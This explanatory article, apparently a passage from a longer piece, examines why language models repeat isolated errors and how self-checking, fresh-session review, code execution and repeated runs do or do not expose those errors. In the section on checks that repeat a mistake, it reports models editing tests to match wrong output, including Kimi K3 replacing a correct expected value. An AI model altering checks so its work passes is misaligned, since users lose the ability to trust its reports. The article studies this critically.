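The results for Llama 3 and 3.1 are less convincing. The method counts a change of two runs out of ten as reliable, but an unchanged model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would show a gap at least that large between two sets of ten runs about half the time. The paper also gives two different counts of the questions that got worse, 10.3% and 13.5% of the total. Still, many of the changes were large, and the median was five runs out of ten.

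For the Llama update, a quarter of the changes flagged by single runs at temperature 0 weren't reliable by Cacioli's measure, and the runs missed 42% of the reliable changes. The rates in the table above probably contain both kinds of error.

The two updates, to Llama and Qwen, also had almost unrelated effects on the questions that could be compared (a correlation of 0.11). Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. This is what one would expect if updates create failures specific to one model. Neither study checked whether comparable models still solve the questions that the updated models now get wrong, so these may be isolated failures but are not confirmed.

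A failure can also appear in one version of a closed model and disappear in the next. *ContractBench* (2026) tested AI agents three times on each of 33 tasks. GPT-5 passed 71% of its runs, GPT-5.1 passed 48% and GPT-5.2 passed 75%. Failures caused by a wrong value became more common in GPT-5.1 and then less common in GPT-5.2. The drop in GPT-5.1 was measured across the whole set of tasks, not on a single item.

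Model updates are the best-measured source of new failures. But attributing a particular failure to an update explains little, because it only identifies when the failure appeared. The underlying cause may be new data, a wrong reward or chance.

### What pushes models towards the same errors

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a misconception common on the web can end up in all of the models. Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.6 on public web pages, but also on data provided by other companies, contractors and consenting users, and on data it generated itself. An error that only one model makes is more likely to come from the private data, which outsiders can't inspect.

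*Distillation*, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher), also spreads errors. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses mathematically how far the student is from the teacher and from the truth. The student can get closer to the teacher while staying just as far from the truth, because it also copies the teacher's errors.

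*ErrOPD* (2026) tested this by planting an error. The researchers trained a teacher on lists, some of which broke off after the seventh item, so that it made the same mistake in 2.25% of its outputs. They then trained students with two measures of the difference between teacher and student. If T(x) and S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to an output x, these are

forward KL = Σ T(x) log(T(x)/S(x)),

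reverse KL = Σ S(x) log(S(x)/T(x)).

Whether a student model inherits a teacher's rare error can depend on the training method as well as on the teacher. Forward KL weights each output by how often the teacher produces it, so it penalizes a student that never makes the error. Reverse KL weights outputs by how often the student produces them, so an error the student never makes adds nothing to the loss. Students trained with forward KL made the error in 99 of 6,400 samples, about two thirds of the teacher's rate, while those trained with reverse KL never made it in 6,400 samples.

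Distillation also passes natural errors from teacher to student, at least outside language. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied programs that classify the sprays of particles produced in physics experiments. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than an identical student did when trained without a teacher. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added.

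A student model can inherit errors from the teacher it was distilled from, so its failures are less isolated when the teacher is among the models compared. If the student is compared only with unrelated models, an inherited error could look like an isolated failure. Companies often don't disclose which models they distilled from, so an evaluator may not know whether the comparison includes the teacher.

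### Unknown causes in closed models

Nobody outside the company knows the cause of most reported isolated failures of closed models, because outsiders can't see the training data, the rewards or the weights. For example, GPT-5.5's trouble with the car wash question could come from its training data, rewards that favoured a certain kind of advice, chance, or the settings used in those sessions.

People outside the company can narrow the possibilities a little. Rewording the question tests for a glitch token, and running an older snapshot, if the company still offers it, can show whether the failure came with an update. Distinguishing a wrong label from an unlucky seed would require the company's training records and probably a new training run. Even with full access to its models, Anthropic first attributed answer thrashing to wrong labels and later found cases that wrong labels didn't explain.

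## Why self-checking often leaves the error in place

A user who doubts an answer often asks the model to check it, either in the same session or in a new one. This *self-check* can fail in two ways.

Sometimes the model repeats its answer without looking for the error, even though it would recognise the mistake if something drew attention to it. The remedy is to make it look, for example by telling it to search for mistakes or by presenting the work as someone else's.

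In other cases the model checks its answer and still confirms it, because the check relies on the same false information. A model that has wrongly learned that aluminium is the lightest structural metal won't find the error by rereading its answer, and needs information from another source.

A mistaken belief is the more likely cause of an isolated failure. A check that amounts to solving the problem again is about as likely to reach the right answer as any other run. One recheck will often expose the error on a problem that the model solves half the time, but on a problem that it solves in 2% of runs, a recheck would find the right answer about once in fifty tries.

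### Before reasoning models

Early research on self-correction was mostly discouraging. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work published up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct its answers to general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting the same model. Huang and colleagues, for example, had tried this without success on grade-school maths and general knowledge, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

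Several positive results for self-correction depended on unrealistic setups. Some experiments used the correct answers, which a user doesn't have, to give feedback. Others started with weak prompts, which made the first answers easy to improve. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was the models' own feedback, since models often couldn't tell what was wrong with their answers. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after training on large amounts of correction data.

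Those models are obsolete, and most of the studies couldn't distinguish a model that lacked the knowledge to find an error from one that had the knowledge but didn't use it.

### Errors the model doesn't look for

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model corrects the same error in two different places. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and a wrong answer. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the wrong answer is placed at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In one example, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected it when it came from the user, but ended its turn without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

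A model that corrects the user's error must have the knowledge to correct its own. The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of this ability that is lost when the error is in the model's own output:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On one set of maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% of the time when it was in its own output. Its blind spot, the relative drop between the two rates, was 1 − 0.655/0.974 = 0.328. A blind spot of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and a negative one means the model corrects itself more often than it corrects the user.

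The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as which letter comes after A
- 1,313 GSM8K word problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution
- 448 harder maths problems, with real mistakes from earlier language models

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering, or had reasoning turned off.

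This figure describes what models do when nobody asks them to check. A model can naturally stop after finishing an answer, but it is expected to respond to a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of who wrote the error and where it appears in the conversation, so the figure doesn't show that models favour their own work.

#### The effect of "Wait"

Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the GSM8K problems, it raised the models' average accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error was in the user's message. "But" and "However" raised accuracy to about 61%. The models could correct most of these errors when the added word made the answer look unfinished.

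Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model change a correct answer. Users of most closed models also can't write part of the model's reply, so they would have to ask the model to reconsider in a new message, which is a different test.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five datasets commonly used to train models to follow instructions, the typical example contained no words like "Wait" or "However". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the dataset with 30 reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than better maths, since over 98% of those examples weren't about maths, while two of the three test sets were.

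Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had small or even negative blind spots. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own output only 4.5% of the time, averaged over the three sets. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning reasoning on raised it to 89.4%.

#### Errors the models made themselves

An inserted error may be one the model would never make, so Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made themselves and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the source of the errors.

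This is a lower bound on how many errors the models knew enough to catch, because a model may fail to use its knowledge both when an error appears to be its own and when it appears to be someone else's. But about nine in ten errors remained even when they appeared to be someone else's, so for these models, changing who seems to have made the mistake would leave most real errors in place.

#### Proposed mechanisms

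In two small models, Tsui found a direction in the hidden states that separates text in the model's own reply from text in the user's message. Steering Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states towards the user's side raised its correction rate on the GSM8K problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states in this direction, so it must work another way.

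Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They describe how a small disturbance in the model's hidden state carries over from each step to the next, using one matrix per step, and multiply the matrices together. The *spectral radius* ρ of the product is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Repeatedly applying the product shrinks a disturbance if ρ is below 1. The paper argues that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is 1 or more, and that a word such as "Wait" removes it if the word's relative effect on the hidden state is greater than

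(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The theory contradicts itself. It predicts a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more, but in that range this threshold is zero or negative, so any word would be enough to remove the blind spot. The paper calls the threshold "vacuous" in that range. To explain the success of "Wait", the paper uses a ρ of 0.95, at which the theory predicts no blind spot.

The reported data are also inconsistent. The paper gives 64.5% as the average blind spot of its four language models before any correction, but the individual figures are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 36%. The theory is therefore not a good reason to expect any particular remedy to work.

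### Reviewing in a fresh session

Opening a new session is an easy way to make a model treat its work as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed each piece under four conditions, three times under each condition. In the table, *F1* combines the two percentages before it and is high only if both are high.

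| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session given only the work beat all three alternatives. In the second version, Song excluded one batch of same-session reviews because the records couldn't be verified, and found that two of the three advantages had come from a single round. Only the advantage over a second review in the same session remained (p = 0.004).

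Even that comparison is flawed, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, while the program that matched findings to errors used Korean descriptions. The results suggest that a second review should be done in a new session, but not that a fresh session beats a single ordinary review. All four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

A fresh session removes the earlier conversation but doesn't change the model's weights, so it can help if the conversation was steering the model towards its answer, but not if the model would make the same mistake without it. An isolated failure already recurs across fresh sessions, because every run takes place in one.

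Song found a similar limit when applying the method to the paper itself. A fresh session found 15 errors in the draft but missed that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Another session, asked to verify the references, found the incorrect names. Song suggests that models rarely flag citations as doubtful because they can't verify them without external tools.

### Errors the model examines and accepts

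The clearest evidence that a model's answers and its checks share mistakes comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer such questions. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh session, where it was given the image and the question. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

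Because a lenient judge would accept many wrong answers from any model, the researchers had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with *odds ratios* from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model had a 50% chance of accepting another model's error, it would have a 70% chance of accepting its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and a 90% chance at 8.53. The judges saw neither the earlier conversation nor a label saying who wrote the answer, so neither can explain the difference.

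Hiding the models' first answers from them didn't help much. When they tried again on questions they had got wrong, without seeing their first answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds, they corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. When the model's second attempt gave a different answer, they asked it to name the smallest visible difference that would decide between the two answers. A fresh session then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. So some shared errors can be found without outside information, by asking the model a question it hasn't already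 answered wrongly. But the method needs a second attempt that differs from the first, and a model that keeps giving the same answer rarely produces one.

These models are much weaker than current frontier models, and medical images are unusually hard for them. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports a similar gap on logic puzzles for QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model. QwQ-32B recognized 44.1% of flawed reasoning written by another model and 17.3% of its own. The two sets contained different errors, so its own may have been harder to spot.

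### What reasoning models do when they recheck

Reasoning models check their work without being asked, and their checks of individual steps are useful. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a typical chain of reasoning contains about 19 checks of individual steps and about six of the finished answer. When a check of a step led to a correction, the corrected step was more likely to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. Most checks of the finished answer, however, just restated it.

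In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning helps after a model first reaches an answer. They collected 3,427 attempts at competition maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and located every point where a possible answer appeared. Over 90% of the reasoning between one such answer and the next left the answer unchanged or moved from one right answer to another. Usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

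The 2% understates how well the models correct errors, because many of the first answers were already right. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that 85–95% of rechecks merely confirm earlier steps, but that figure also includes steps that were already right. Models can also recover from an error without visibly correcting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases even though they had not corrected an inserted error in their reasoning.

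Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on examples with different amounts of rechecking. Increasing the number of possible answers per example from one to six raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and better correction afterwards added only 0.3 points. Training aimed directly at checking may do more. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practising that task.

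#### Right answers that turn wrong

A model asked to check its answer again may abandon a right one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), several models answered questions, then reviewed and revised their answers without outside help. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers put right | Right answers turned wrong |
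|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

SAT is a type of logic puzzle in which the solver sets each variable to true or false to make a formula true. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions.

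When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed its answers on HLE, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy still rose slightly because it had many more wrong answers to correct, but the increase could be due to chance. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which the model could easily change to wrong ones. The study didn't compare reviewing an answer with simply answering again, so part of the change may be ordinary variation between attempts.

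The SAT results are much better because the model can check a proposed solution by substituting the values into each part of the formula. This is far easier than finding a solution and doesn't repeat the original search. The model has no similar shortcut for an expert question about a fact it has wrong.

None of these experiments was limited to items that a model fails on every run. Rechecking should help less on those items, because the model has already failed them many times. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a related finding by Li (2026) that weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than stronger models, whose errors were deeper.

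Reasoning training has largely taught models to catch inserted errors that they would recognise if they looked. The errors that remain after long reasoning have usually survived several checks already, so asking the model to check again is unlikely to remove them.

### Checks that bring in new information

Some checks produce a result that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. In the earlier problem about Julia's spoons, a model might correctly write x + 5 − 3 = 12 but make an algebra mistake and answer 4. Substituting 4 back into the equation gives 4 + 5 − 3 = 6, not 12, which exposes the mistake because substitution doesn't repeat the faulty step.

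Running code is a stronger check than rereading, because the computer does the calculation. A model can reread a wrong sum and approve it, but it can't change what a program prints. A *proof checker*, such as Lean, uses fixed rules to test whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. It rejects an invalid step no matter how plausible it looks or how often the model writes it.

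*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) measured the effect of letting six recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, run their code. The models wrote programs for 17 engineering calculations, such as how a structure bends or vibrates. Each model made five single-pass attempts at each task, and five more in which it could run and revise its code.

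In the simpler of two setups, models that ran code succeeded on 10 of the 102 model-task pairs where all five single-pass attempts had failed. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from no successes to five out of five on a simulation of a vibrating bar, and Claude Opus 5 went from none to two on another task. Luck could explain a few such gains, but it is unlikely to explain a change from none to five.

The models could also use many more tokens when they ran code, so the feedback may not explain the whole gain. Running code did not always help, and results got worse on 12 pairings in the same setup.

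#### When the check repeats the mistake

A check helps only if its expected result is right, and the model that gave the answer often supplies that result too. Suppose a model misreads the spoon problem and counts the three used spoons as extra ones. It writes x + 5 + 3 = 12 and again answers 4. Substituting gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the wrong answer passes. A program would compute the same sum, and a proof checker would accept a valid proof that this equation has the solution 4. None of these checks tests whether the equation matches the story.

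Hamdi and colleagues found many cases like this among 249 programs that the models submitted and that failed an independent evaluation. A panel of other models classified what had gone wrong with the tests, and could place one program in several categories.

- In 73.1% of cases the tests missed relevant conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape.
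- In 28.5% the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program. Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the same reading to work out the expected results. Its tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks.
- In 12.0% the model changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program. Kimi K3 had a correct expected value in one test and replaced it with a calculation that matched its wrong output.

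In that last case, the check produced evidence of an error, but the model kept its mistake. A user who relies on a model's tests therefore needs to see whether the model changed them after a failure. The percentages apply only to failed programs, so they don't show how often tests catch errors successfully.

Models also find more of their own faults when they write tests before code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests that a model wrote after its own faulty code found about 14% of the faults, while tests it wrote before any code found 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the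 bug.

Writing the tests first prevents the model from copying a mistake from its code into the tests, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding of the task. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, three quarters of the faults still went undetected, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to expose. If a model misreads the task every time, its tests will probably contain the same misreading whether it writes them before or after the code.

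The expected result then has to come from another source, such as a published worked example, a measurement, a person who knows the subject, or a different model that doesn't make the same mistake. For some questions, calculation doesn't help. A program could compare the time it takes to walk and to drive 50 metres to the car wash, but it would account for the need to bring the car only if the model had already included that requirement.

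## Telling a real blind spot from difficulty, weakness and luck

If model A fails an item and model B solves it in one run each, that is very weak evidence that A has a blind spot that B lacks. Suppose each model has a 70% chance of solving any given item on a test. The chance that A fails an item and B solves it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. On a test of 1,000 items, A would fail about 210 that B solves, and vice versa, even though neither model has a blind spot.

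### How many failures are enough

The table shows what an evaluator can conclude when a model fails every run of an item.

| Runs, all failed | Chance of this if the model solves the item 70% of the time | Expected number among 1,000 such items | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 300 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.027 | 27 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.006 | 26% |
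| 30 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 10% |

With three runs per item, about 27 of the 1,000 items would look like blind spots through bad luck alone. With ten runs, there would almost certainly be none.

The last column gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the model's success rate. This is the rate p at which n straight failures would happen 5% of the time, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A model that has failed all ten runs might therefore still solve the item a quarter of the time. Lowering the bound to 10% takes about 30 straight failures.

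The model that succeeds needs repeated runs too. Suppose that A solves an item in none of ten runs and B solves it in seven of ten. If both were equally likely to solve it, the chance that all seven successes would be B's is 120 in 77,520, or about 0.15%. That is convincing evidence of a real difference if the evaluator picked the item in advance, but less convincing if the item turned up in a search through 1,000, where luck could produce one or two such splits.

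These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which may not be true. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that a provider could break this assumption by caching responses or changing its service over time. Spreading the runs over several days is an easy precaution.

### Items that a model solves only sometimes

Luck affects results most on items that a model solves on some runs and fails on others, and the share of such items varies widely between tests. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. If models solved every problem 70% of the time, the figure would be only 17%, so a given model solved most problems either almost always or almost never.

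Other tests are much less stable. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a scientific simulator, GPT-5.1 attempted 200 questions four times with the same tools. For 59% of the questions, it was right on some runs and wrong on others. Setting the temperature to 0 may not reduce this variation. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared scores over 30 repeated runs and found about as much spread at temperature 0 as at 0.7.

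The number of unstable items that an evaluator sees also depends on the number of runs. If a model solves an item with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one success and one failure in r runs is

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r.

At q = 0.9, the chance of mixed results is 18% for two runs and 65% for ten. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* to warn against treating the share of mixed results as a fixed property of the tasks. In their five sets of agent runs, 22% to 41% of model-task pairs had mixed results. One agent solved one task from the Django software project in nine of ten runs and another task in only one. Running each task once could easily have given the same result on both.

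Published benchmark results seldom include enough runs to check a single item, and there is a sound reason for this. Zhou and colleagues write the variance of a model's average score as

(1/N) × (difficulty variance + run variance / R),

where N is the number of problems and R is the number of runs of each. More runs shrink only the second part, while more problems shrink both. On their benchmark, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the uncertainty range of a typical model's score by only about 14%. A benchmark designer who wants an accurate average should therefore usually pay for more problems, but someone investigating a suspected blind spot needs more runs of the same problem.

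### Retesting an item chosen because it failed

An evaluator who picks an item because a model failed it has to rerun the model on that item. The first runs can't serve as evidence, because the evaluator would not have picked the item if the model had solved it.

If a model solves each of 1,000 items 70% of the time and never solves one other item, a real blind spot, it will fail about 28 items in all three of its first runs. Of these suspects, 27 are false. Ten fresh runs of each suspect would separate them, because the false ones would average seven successes, and the chance that any of them fails all ten is about 0.00016. Including the first three runs, which all failed, would lower a false suspect's estimated success rate from its true 70% to about 54%, or seven successes in 13 runs.

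The benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) shows the effect of choosing questions by failure. It first tested each proposed question on several leading models, and kept the question if the models failed or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. Models still got a few of the final questions right, and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. The paper attributes this to noise in the models' output and warns against reading much into small changes near zero.

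*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker filter for a set of questions that are easy for people. It ran each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept the question if at least one of the 20 runs had an error. A question that every model solved 95% of the time would pass this filter 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). In the final test, which also included variants of the chosen questions, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Newer models may account for some of these high scores, but an error in the selection runs was poor evidence that a model would keep failing the question.

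A model chosen for comparison because it solved the item once also needs fresh runs, since that one success may have been luck, like Sonar's on the car wash question.

### A world without specialization

Fresh runs can rule out bad luck, but repeated failure may still mean that the item is hard or the model is weak. Shi and Assunção studied how to separate these causes in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), which looks at coding agents, models that fix reported problems ("issues") in software. Retrying helps after a bad run, and a stronger model helps if the first one is weak, but if every model fails on the issue, it is better to stop or ask a person.

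They begin with a toy world in which each run is an independent coin flip whose odds depend only on the issue and the model. Model A solves every issue with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6, so A is the better choice on every issue. At least one of them succeeds on 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% of issues, which is 18 percentage points more than A solves alone. Running A twice would do even better, at 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. The gain therefore comes from having a second attempt, not from any strength that B has and A lacks.

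The 18 points are an *oracle gap*, the share of items that at least one model solves minus the share that the best single model solves. People often cite such gaps as evidence that models have different strengths. To judge whether a real gap supports this, one has to know how large it would be without any specialization.

#### The Rasch and two-parameter models

Shi and Assunção estimated this with two standard models from educational testing. The *Rasch model* gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

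P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

If model A has an ability of 1 and model B an ability of 0, A solves an item of difficulty 0 with probability 73% and B with probability 50%. At difficulty 2, the probabilities are 27% and 12%. A has the higher chance on every item, so neither model specializes in this example.

B, the weaker model, still beats A fairly often. On the easier item, the chance that only A succeeds is 0.73 × 0.50 = 0.365, and the chance that only B succeeds is 0.27 × 0.50 = 0.135. So when exactly one of them solves the item, 27% of the time it is B. This percentage is the same for the harder item because in the Rasch model it depends only on the difference in ability.

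The *two-parameter model* adds a slope a for each item, which measures how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With a slope of 2, A's chance of solving the item of difficulty 0 rises to 88% while B's stays at 50%, and B's share of the one-sided wins falls to 12%. Chance matters less on items with steeper slopes, but the order of the models is the same on every item with a positive slope.

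#### Real results against the reference

Shi and Assunção fitted both statistical models to the results of seven recent language models that had each attempted once all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They then simulated the test 500 times with the same abilities and difficulties but no specialization, and compared the simulated results with the real ones.

The best single model solved 76.8% of the issues, and the seven models between them solved 86.8%, an oracle gap of 10.0 points. When exactly one of two models solved an issue, it was the weaker one in 24.6% of cases. Both the gap and this percentage were within the range that the two-parameter simulations produced by chance. In a larger group of 23 models, the gap was 12.4 points and the weaker model was the sole solver in 17.7% of such cases. Neither figure was significantly higher than in the simulations.

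So on this benchmark, a list of issues that model A fails and model B solves would look much the same if no model had any blind spots. This doesn't prove that blind spots don't exist. Shi and Assunção note that they haven't measured how much specialization their comparison could detect, and with one run per issue, a few real blind spots could easily go unnoticed among the differences caused by luck.

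#### What recurred on new runs

Repeated runs make a better test. Shi and Assunção used an older public dataset with at least four runs of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, on each of 522 issues. They randomly split each model's runs on an issue into two halves. They used the first half to find *upsets*, issues on which the weaker model did better, and the second half to check whether the upsets recurred. They averaged the results over 200 random splits.

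In the second half of the runs, 44% of the upsets recurred, compared with the 19% expected from luck alone (p = 0.004), so some of the weaker model's advantages were real. But most upsets did not recur, and those that did were on only about 15 of the 522 issues.

Shi and Assunção also attributed 53% of the variation in the results to the difficulty of the issue, 42% to differences between runs, and 4.6% to specialization. Specialization was so rare that knowing about it helped little in practice. Choosing the model for each issue by past runs on that issue raised the success rate on new runs by only 0.09 points, compared with always using the better model.

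A small share of the variation can still include consistent failures. Suppose two models each solve about half of all items, and on one item in a hundred, one always fails and the other always succeeds. These would be perfect blind spots, but they would account for only about 1% of the variation in the results. The 4.6% figure is a reason to doubt any particular claim of a blind spot until it has been retested, but a claim that survives a retest shouldn't be dismissed because the overall share is small.

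These figures may not apply directly to current models. The two Llama models are old and, because they come from the same family, may be more alike than models from different companies. They also differ greatly in size, so they aren't comparable, and a failure counts as isolated only when comparable models solve the problem. The study also covers only one kind of task. Potatmitis and colleagues tested 12 models on tasks ranging from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets, and they list the pairing of model and item among the main sources of variation in their scores. Another 26.7% of the variation remained unexplained.

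### Correcting for lucky winners

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, found more specialization than Shi and Assunção did. They ran 21 models ten times each on every question in 16 benchmarks covering programming, science, medicine and other subjects. They then asked how well someone would do by always choosing the best model for each question.

The highest ten-run average on a question tends to overestimate how often the best model solves it, because the top scorer is often just the luckiest model. If all 21 models solved a question exactly half the time, the best would on average get 7.9 of its ten runs right, and the worst only 2.1. An evaluator who looks for the worst model on each question will likewise find apparent weaknesses that are only bad luck.

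Fowler and colleagues corrected for this in two ways:

- They calculated the figure from different numbers of runs, fitted a curve, and extended it to the value it would reach with unlimited runs.
- They fitted a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic and each language model has an aptitude for each topic. They then picked the best model for each question by its estimated chance of success instead of its observed results.

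The correction lowered the average from 89.4% to 88.8%. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, leaving a gap of 6.4 points. Without specialization, the strongest model would be the best choice for every question and the corrected gap would be zero.

These results may not conflict with those of Shi and Assunção. Ten runs reveal differences that a single run can't, and Fowler and colleagues included several models built for programming alongside general ones. In their simulations, the gap also grew as the topics became more varied. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because the corrected gap was about 8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which also tests agents.

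The size of the remaining gap is uncertain. In the paper's simulations, a simple curve fits well only with about 50 runs or more, so with ten runs the researchers had to use a more complicated curve. If that curve corrects too little, some of the 6.4 points are still due to luck. Fowler and colleagues would also benefit from a large gap, because they work at Martian, which develops software for routing questions between models. The paper's title gives a much bigger number, 82%, for the share of errors users could avoid. That figure assumes ten attempts by every model and a perfect, free judge to pick the right answer, so much of it comes from extra attempts, as in the toy world.

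### Seeds, prompts and answer letters

A model can also fail an item repeatedly because of how the evaluator ran the test. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether shared random seeds, shared example questions or a preference for one answer letter could make a model get a group of questions wrong together. A lack of knowledge that all the questions require could produce the same pattern.

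#### Shared seeds and prompts

Sampling also starts from a seed. If every question in one pass through a test has the same seed, every question gets the same random numbers. A draw that favours the letter B then favours it on every question, so in that pass the model tends to get questions with the answer B right and the others wrong.

Ali detected such groups by calculating how strongly each pair of questions went right or wrong together over many passes. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of correlations is high when many questions succeed and fail as a group. With N questions and K passes, chance alone should produce values up to about

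(1 + √(N/K))².

With a separate seed for every answer, the value for Qwen2.5-7B was 2.56, below the limit of 2.74. With one seed per pass, it was 10.00, far above the limit of 2.69. None of the 12 experiments with separate seeds exceeded the limit.

Shared examples had a similar effect. Evaluators often put a few solved questions before the real one to show the format, and Ali used the same five for every question in a pass. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters from these examples. Qwen2.5-7B didn't, but its results were still more alike in passes that shared an example.

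Reusing the same seed and examples is riskier when an evaluator is testing one suspicious item. Ten runs with the same seed are nearly copies of one run, so a single unlucky draw could look like ten independent failures. If all ten runs start with the same examples, those examples may be causing the failure. Each run should have its own seed, and some runs should have different examples or none.

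#### A favourite letter

Ali also gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models, four times each, shifting the options by one letter each time. The smallest Llama model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered A to 81% of the questions in their original order. It did well when the correct answer was at A, and worse than random guessing when the correct answer was at any other letter.

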